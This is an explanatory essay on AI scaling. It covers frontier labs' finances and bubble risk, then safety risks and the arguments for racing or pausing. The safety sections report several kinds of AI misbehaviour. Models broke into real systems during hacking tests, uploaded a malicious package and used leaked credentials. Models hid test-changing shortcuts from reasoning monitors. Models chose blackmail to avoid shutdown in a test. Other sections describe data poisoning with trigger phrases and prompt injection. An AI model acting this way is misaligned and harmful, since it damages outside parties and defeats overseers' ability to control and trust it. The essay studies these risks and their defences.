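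Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if it can't. On this reading, investors are betting on fully automated AI research, which no laboratory has yet achieved.

### Who captures the gains

Anthropic earned just over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. If competition halved its prices and customers bought no more tokens, revenue would fall to $5.8 billion, barely more than the $5.6 billion compute bill. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to lower its prices.

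Even at the slowest price decline Epoch AI estimates, work that costs a dollar today will cost 11 cents next year. A developer can keep its revenue up only if customers use many more tokens or pay extra for a better model.

How long a better model stays better therefore matters a great deal. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best model with downloadable weights, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Many companies can run a downloadable model on their own hardware and compete to offer it cheaply.

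Suppose a closed model costs $5 billion to develop and makes $2 billion a month after running costs, until a free model matches it. The developer makes a $1 billion profit if its lead lasts three months, but loses $1 billion if it lasts only two. Because a one-month delay can turn a profit into a loss, the developer has a strong reason to keep moving quickly.

The example exaggerates how quickly customers leave. Models with equal benchmark scores can differ in reliability, and a company that has built its software around Claude or ChatGPT has to retest everything before switching. Some companies also don't want to use Chinese models. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters even though strong open models were available. At least for now, a leading developer can charge far more than it costs to serve its customers.

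Suppliers may capture more of the gains than developers do. Memory makers benefit from higher memory prices whether or not the models that run on their chips ever make a profit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it, use its models and compete with it. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their online marketplaces. Their shares become more valuable if Anthropic does well, and Google still benefits if Anthropic loses customers to Gemini, Google's own model.

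Users have usually gained the most from new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations over the previous half-century. If the cloud companies captured the same share, AI would have to create about $8.7 trillion of value a year, more than 7% of the world economy's annual output, to cover the $191 billion in write-offs from 2026.

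That calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. The cloud companies don't spend all their money on AI, and innovators usually earn most of their profits early, before competitors catch up. But the calculation shows how AI could be enormously valuable to the world and still be a bad investment.

### Evidence from the wider economy

If AI is already creating value on this scale, that value should eventually appear in national statistics. Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom.

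These effects are small for such a large building boom because most of the money is spent on imports. When an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, so GDP doesn't change. Only the American work of designing, housing and running the server adds to GDP.

GDP can also rise while companies build data centres that later turn out to be useless. A rise in productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, is better evidence that AI is helping. Furman called the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". In June 2026, the investment bank Goldman Sachs pointed out that few companies quantify what they gain from AI.

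Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is more optimistic. He thinks companies are starting to benefit from their earlier investments in AI, and estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average rate of the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*).

Brynjolfsson explains weak early results with the "productivity J-curve". Companies first spend money and staff time on new software, training and reorganisation, which produces little that statisticians can measure. Measured productivity may even fall, then rise once the changes start to work. This could explain the weak results so far, but a technology that never raises productivity would look the same in its early years. A single year of strong productivity growth could also have other causes.

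Large gains on individual tasks can easily go unnoticed in national figures. If AI saves a quarter of the time on tasks that make up a tenth of all work, it saves 2.5% of total working time. Spread over five years, that is about half a percentage point a year, which would be a substantial gain for a rich economy but hard to separate from normal year-to-year variation.

People who don't use AI are already paying part of the cost of AI investment, because data centres buy the same chips that go into laptops. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote on its blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), that this investment has pushed up the prices of components such as memory chips and that consumers are starting to pay more for electronics.

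### Whether it is a bubble

In a bubble, investors pay prices that later profits can't justify. Pichai told the BBC in November 2025 that there were "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom and that no company, including Google, would be immune if the boom collapsed.

One concern is that some of the money returns to the investor as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it on renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales, and the laboratory can use its larger computing supply to raise more money at a higher valuation, which makes the cloud company's stake more valuable. Both companies look more successful, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

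Circular deals can't explain all of the growth, because there is real demand for these products, at least at current prices. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the same period. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to the 11,900 reported in the prospectus. OpenAI's Ultrafast service had more demand than it could meet.

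But strong demand does not rule out a bubble. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could sell capacity on, and several went bankrupt even though internet traffic kept growing. People went on using the cables for decades, but AI chips age much faster, so idle ones would be worth much less by the time demand caught up.

Whether Anthropic can pay its $441 billion of fixed commitments depends on how quickly its growth slows. If it has to pay them evenly over five years, they will cost about $22 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue. If revenue keeps growing by 45% a quarter, it will reach about $74 billion a quarter in a year, and Anthropic can pay easily. If revenue grows by 10% a quarter, it will reach only $25 billion, which leaves little for staff and everything else.

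In practice the payments start lower and some contracts run for up to 20 years, so Anthropic has more time than this suggests. It also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. With the $81.3 billion it then raised, it could make such payments for more than two years without any revenue. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it expects its growth to slow.

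## Safety concerns raised by more data, longer context and faster output

Any sufficiently capable model can help a criminal write malware, whether its ability comes from more text, a better design or more reinforcement learning. Scaling training data, context length and inference speed also adds risks specific to each. A larger training set contains more material that nobody has checked, a longer context window lets an agent work longer without supervision, and faster output leaves people less time to step in. Anyone arguing for rapid scaling has to weigh these risks too.

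### Training text that nobody has read

The 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fill about 33 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. A person checking one document a minute, day and night, would need about 63,000 years, so developers use software to filter them. If one document in a million contains something dangerous and the filter catches 99% of those, about 330 still get through. With ten times as much text, the same filter would miss about 3,300.

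In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. The non-profit that compiled the collection withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. This did not change the models that developers had already trained on the collection, because deleting training data doesn't alter a trained model's weights.

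Models can also memorize private details from their training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some of these appeared in only one document. In a later study, Carlini and others found that models reproduce more of their training text if they are larger, if the passage appears more often in the data, or if the prompt includes more of the surrounding text. A developer who makes up for a shortage of text by training on the same text four times therefore also makes the model more likely to repeat private details from it.

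### Planted text

Some people may put harmful documents on the web, hoping that developers will collect them as training data. An attacker might want a model that behaves normally until a certain phrase, called a trigger, appears in its input, and then does something its developer never intended. Ordinary tests can easily miss this behavior because they don't contain the trigger.

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, adding more training data would protect models, since even 0.1% of DeepSeek's training text is 33 billion tokens, the equivalent of 330,000 Harry Potter books.

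*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that the number of malicious documents needed to poison a model hardly changed with scale. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, whether it had 600 million parameters and 6 billion training tokens or 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities conducted the study.

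If attackers need to plant no more documents to compromise a larger model, scaling up training data helps them, because a developer who collects more of the web draws on more places where someone could have planted text.

This result may not hold for larger or more heavily overtrained models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest model Souly and colleagues tested. They also trained with at most twice Hoffmann's ratio of tokens to parameters, and developers go far beyond that. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour, so an attacker might need more poisoned documents to affect a heavily overtrained model.

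Gibberish is also more of a nuisance than a danger. The more worrying result came from planting examples in the data used to train finished models further, which could make a model respond to a trigger by complying with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data. Tampering with this smaller, more closely guarded dataset would be harder than posting a web page. But developers now buy many of the examples in it from outside contractors, and a contractor could plant malicious ones.

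### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer who doesn't want a model to help with biological weapons can train it to refuse, or remove the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried the second approach on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

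O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats, and found them resistant to more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for models whose weights are public, since anyone can train those further. It also held up much better than the exclusion of human viruses from Evo 2, which other researchers partly undid.

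The main limit of filtering training data is that a model can still use information it wasn't trained on. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the context, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Larger context windows make this easier. A ten-million-token window can hold about a hundred books, so a user who already has the dangerous material can supply many books' worth of what the developer removed. Filtering still helps against people who don't know what to look for.

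Filtering also removes useful knowledge, a loss that general tests may not show. A paper on how a virus evades immunity can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. If the filter removes it, the model becomes less useful for some of the biology that developers cite as a reason for scaling. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out, because much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge.

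*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, suggests a way to reduce this drawback. The method puts knowledge that has both good and dangerous uses in separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. A vetted vaccine laboratory could get the full model, while everyone else gets a version with the virology module switched off. This works best while the developer controls the weights. The developer would have to delete the dangerous modules before releasing the weights to the public.

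### Untrusted text in a long context

An agent receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this confusion "prompt injection". For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's other messages to a stranger.

Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains such a line. An agent that reads ten pages has a 0.1% chance of encountering one, while an agent that fills a ten-million-token window with 10,000 pages has a 63% chance. The agent may well ignore the line, but the longer context gives the attacker many more attempts.

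Willison has pointed out that an agent is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. A law firm that loads its client files, the other side's documents and its email into one context has all three. It could use separate agents for the client files and the outside documents, but it would then lose part of the benefit of a large context window.

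Very long inputs can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### When long tasks go wrong

The most detailed evidence on long tasks comes from *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Each test asked the model to find a secret on a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

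In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that were scanning new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

Throughout the run, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September the company had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards carrying on. It showed each result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the history, and they judged 79% of the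 results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions.

The bias grew as the run went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By about action 250, the figure was around 15%. It fell to almost zero after the software first condensed the model's history, then jumped to about 40% after the second time. An agent's account of its own situation may therefore depend on which details happen to remain in a summary.

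Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing in the context | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This is a problem for long tasks, because an agent often gets its rules at the start and may have taken thousands of actions since then by the second day. But three turns is not long, and the reminder was still in the context window, so a larger window wouldn't have helped. Repeating the rules before each risky action might help, and it adds very little overhead.

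Mythos 5 settled on its plan at about action 67 of 1,881, so length doesn't explain the original decision either. The drift helps explain why so little of what the model saw afterwards made it stop.

The length of the run contributed more clearly to some of the other incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 tried about 1,800 actions on the proper target without success, then looked elsewhere and attacked a real company with a nearly identical name. An internal research model kept to its task until the target machine shut down after 24 hours, as the test software had scheduled. When Anthropic replayed that moment and gave the model a proper way to quit, it always quit within four turns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its impossible task, but the command didn't work.

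The faulty network settings, the missing safeguards and the instruction to hack something would also have been dangerous in a one-hour test. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But the faulty settings don't fully explain the behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it access.

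### Output too fast to read

A person reads about 250 words a minute, or between 5 and 6 tokens a second. OpenAI's Ultrafast service writes up to 750 tokens a second, about 135 times as fast as a person reads. The table also assumes that someone needs five minutes to respond to an alarm and that an automatic safety check takes two seconds for every 500 tokens.

| Output speed | Time to read one hour's output | Tokens written before someone responds | Writing time added by the checks |
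|---|---|---|---|
| 54 tokens per second | 10 hours | 16,000 | 22% |
| 135 tokens per second | 24 hours | 40,500 | 54% |
| 750 tokens per second | 135 hours | 225,000 | 300% |

Even before Ultrafast existed, ordinary output was about ten times too fast to read. Some single answers are also too long to check carefully. Google's Gemini 4 Argon can write up to a million tokens at once, according to *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, an article by 鲍 for a Chinese financial news site. Reading that many would take 50 hours. Reading the 130 billion tokens from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents would take more than 740 years, mostly because there were thousands of agents.

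Speed makes more difference to the last two columns. A fast agent can do much more before anyone reacts, and the same safety check becomes a much larger part of the wait. A customer would hardly notice the check at standard speed, but at Ultrafast speed it makes the writing take four times as long, which wastes most of the speed the customer paid for. The developer then has a reason to check less often, or only after the agent has acted. Alternatively, the developer could run the checks on the same fast chips, if it is willing to use scarce capacity on them.

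People can check an agent's actions instead of reading every token, since an agent does its damage through actions and there are far fewer of them. At ten seconds each, a person could review all 1,881 actions of the Mythos 5 run in a little over five hours. A large developer could do this for one suspicious run, but not for every run.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. At one minute per transcript, reviewing those would have taken a person 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to have Claude check them for misconduct by Claude.

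Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Another type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The separate copies that saw each result alone did much better. This suggests giving some monitors the evidence without the agent's explanation, though those monitors might miss harm that shows up only across many steps.

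### When models stop writing down what they do

Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, in which it may openly discuss taking a shortcut, such as changing a test instead of fixing the program. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally penalised such discussion in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

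The training signal can explain this even if the model has no intention to deceive. A model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and training reinforces whichever works. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had seen the same thing in 2025, when they deliberately penalised such reasoning. Google says the accident illustrates why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

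Newer models may be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A 2025 experiment by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind is somewhat reassuring. When a task was hard enough that the model needed written steps to do it, the model had trouble hiding what it was doing. Serious attacks are presumably hard tasks. But if newer models can do more without written steps, fewer tasks will require them. Lindsey wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly, though the methods for this are still immature. In the assessment of the Mythos 5 incident, these methods gave only weak evidence that the model's internal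 activity differed from what it wrote.

### Training data that improves conduct

More data can also make models safer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fictional scenario in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They think older Claude models often chose blackmail partly because they had been trained on so much science fiction about badly behaved AI. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation they fell back on what they had learned from the stories.

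Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on new stories about AI behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on more of this material worked better, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The kind of data mattered more than the amount. On three similar tests, including one for blackmail, the model misbehaved 22% of the time on average before this training. Training on 30 million tokens of examples in which the model behaved well in near-copies of the tests reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also gave good reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues matched the 1% rate with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which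 the model advised people on their ethical dilemmas.

Adding three million tokens wouldn't noticeably enlarge any model's training data, so these results support writing better data far more than collecting more of it. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice conversations may be one of the better cases, since they improved behaviour in tests that looked quite different from them. But even a successful test covers few of the situations an agent can meet in 30 hours of work.

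Newer models seem to behave better on long tasks. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 test in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects changes to its reinforcement learning, including more training on good conduct, account for some of the improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so the test can't show how often they would mistake the real internet for a simulation.

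## Why the concerns have not stopped the scaling

The heads of AI companies know about these risks, and some now say that AI is moving too fast. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. By then, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of other large AI companies joined the call within two days.

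The last step in the case for rapid scaling is the claim that the gains outweigh the safety risks, or that one developer's restraint would not reduce those risks. Four common arguments support this claim. Another, that much of the risk falls on other people, helps explain why companies are still scaling but does not justify it.

### If one developer stops, others continue

The argument from competition depends on three assumptions: rivals will carry on whatever one developer does, their models will be at least as dangerous, and a developer that falls behind loses its influence over the others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, relies on all three. It warns that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

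A table with invented payoffs shows how two developers can end up racing even if both would prefer not to:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. Each gets 2, when each would have got 5 if both had held back.

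A penalty can change this. If racing carries a fine of 6 and inspectors catch 60% of violations, the expected fine is 3.6. Racing alone is then worth 4.4, less than the 5 each developer gets when both hold back, and holding back is the better choice whatever the other developer does.

Restraint can also become stable if a rushed model is dangerous enough to its own maker. If racing alone is worth only 4, for example, neither developer wants to break a mutual pause, but neither wants to pause alone. A will hold back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will too. Inspections can therefore help even without fines, because they give each developer a reason to trust the other.

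But inspections deter cheating only if they catch it quickly. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, the race lasts two years, and a developer resumes racing as soon as it catches its rival cheating. The rival gains 3 a month until it is caught and loses 3 a month afterwards, so it comes out ahead only if its cheating stays hidden for more than a year. Near the end of the race, too little time remains for the threat of renewed racing to deter cheating, which is a problem if the last models are the most dangerous.

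*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that teams can win by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and the winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

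Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e), and if it undercuts the leader, it expects almost s − Δ. Undercutting doesn't pay as long as:

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on this model to study a promise by developers to share extremely large profits, which would make losing less painful.

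Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The teams in their model can't make enforceable promises about safety, so this finding doesn't rule out inspections. An inspector who confirms that a developer is keeping its promises, but doesn't reveal how capable its AI is, could build trust without intensifying the race.

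Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who race however large the catastrophe would be, because all of them would suffer it and coming second puts a player at a disadvantage. Waiting gives a player little protection if a rival is going to take the same risk anyway.

The argument from competition is weakest where it assumes that rivals won't respond. Releasing a better model puts pressure on other developers to catch up, and holding back relieves that pressure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leader can start a "race to the top", because job candidates and customers who favour a safety practice push other companies to copy it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that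 this draws rivals into the race on capabilities as well as the race on safety, and that Anthropic could promote good practices from second place. Amodei accepts that doing so from second place would work to some extent, but less powerfully.

### The risk falls mostly on other people

A developer can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage its model causes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion expects to make $10 billion from a model that could cause $20 trillion of damage. If the company cares only about money, it will release the model as long as the chance of that damage is below 1%.

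An economist might object that most of the benefits also go to other people. If the model brings the world $100 billion of benefits, society gains on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 0.5%. The company would still accept twice as much risk as society should, but the gap is much smaller than it looks from the damage figure alone. If the company captured an even smaller share of the benefits, it could be more cautious than society would want.

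Adding up benefits and harms hides who receives them. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack isn't compensated by another firm's cheaper software. Liability can make a developer pay for such harm, but only up to the company's value. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want new laws to leave existing liability in place, and both say that liability alone isn't enough to ensure safety.

The fact that extinction would also kill AI executives may not make them cautious enough. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity should. An executive who will otherwise die within 40 years risks those years for a chance of a much longer life, but humanity would also be risking every later generation.

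### What a delay would cost

People who want to move fast also point to the treatments and growth that would arrive later. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighed such gains against extinction in a model where society decides how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. It chooses T to maximise:

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

- δ is the yearly risk of extinction while the AI is in use, so e^(−δT) is the chance of surviving all T years.
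- c is consumption per person, which starts at 1 and grows at rate g.
- u(c) is the value of a year of life at that level of consumption.

Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. Society should stop using the AI once that ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk (g/δ). The ratio rises as people get richer because they have more to lose and extra consumption is worth less to them.

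How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If every doubling of consumption, c, adds the same amount to the value of life, u(c), then u(c) is 6 + ln c. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, u(c) is 7 − 1/c.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
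| Half of the last | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |

The AI is the same in both rows. A slightly higher risk of 2% a year also changes the answer. At that level, g/δ is only 5, and society should never start using the AI in either case.

Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. Society should accept more risk in that case, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption.

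The simple version treats the yearly risk as fixed, so waiting can't make the AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* lets society pause first and, after an error in its code was corrected in August 2025, found that a pause was best in some cases. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* points to a bigger problem, which is that the model assumes society can decide together, the opposite of what the argument from competition assumes.

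Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes further than Jones. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone alive today will eventually die without superintelligence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to those who say that building it would kill everyone, which is that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

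A simplified example shows why Bostrom thinks even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 400, the gamble increases their expected lifespan if the chance of catastrophe is below 90%.

This argument can still support waiting. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a year's delay lets more of today's people survive to benefit if it cuts that risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Bostrom's reasoning can support a substantial delay.

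Bostrom considers only people already alive. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said he had left out the perspective of minimising existential risk and that the best timing overall would depend on other factors too. Counting future generations makes extinction a vastly greater loss but leaves the harm from a year's delay about the same. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's defenders can reply that governments rarely give much weight to people who won't be born for centuries.

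### Safety research needs strong models

When thousands of people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models could barely act as agents and had little ability to deceive. He compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Anthropic adds that a developer pausing alone would lose its ability to do safety research.

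This is a good argument for having built today's models but a weaker one for rushing to build the next ones. Amodei now calls current models a gold mine of insight and wants more time to study them.

Defenders of scaling can reply that the next models will fail in new ways, which researchers can't study until those models exist. But not every safety researcher has to work for a company that trains the models. Anthropic now gives evaluators from METR, the research group that studied experienced programmers, access much like an employee's. If outsiders can study the strongest models this way, safety research could continue even if a developer fell behind, as long as the leading developer gave outsiders access.

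### Safeguards and staged release

Many developers would rather restrict dangerous uses than slow development. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

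Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If rivals were on the trend, defenders had time to benefit from a head start. Anthropic lost about two months of general sales because of the restriction. In August the leading American companies and the government agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

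Staged release, however, only restricts customers' access, and a model can do harm before it is released. Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems while its developer was testing it. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, so capabilities can keep growing while public release is delayed.

Better safeguards inside the company could deal with this if they keep up, but the UK's AI Security Institute doubts they will. It said in November that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

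### Rivalry between states

Governments also argue from competition. President Trump said in the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On 29 September 2026 he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). He backed more data centres at the same time (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. In China, President Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI in April 2025, while also warning of its risks. That July his premier, Li Qiang, proposed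 a global organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise it. Neither government offered to slow down in these statements, but the two countries have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

Amodei doesn't want a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would rather slow down at home while export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

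*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing faces severe problems even for a country that cares only about its own interests. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If the first country to build it would probably lose control of it, winning the race is worth much less than the 8 in the table. This would deter governments only if they believed that their own laboratories, as well as their rivals', would probably lose control.

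### What companies now promise about pausing

Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that promise in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

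The policy in force from July contains two conditional promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
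- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither condition is easy to meet. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a large lead. A single careless competitor is enough to release it from the second promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

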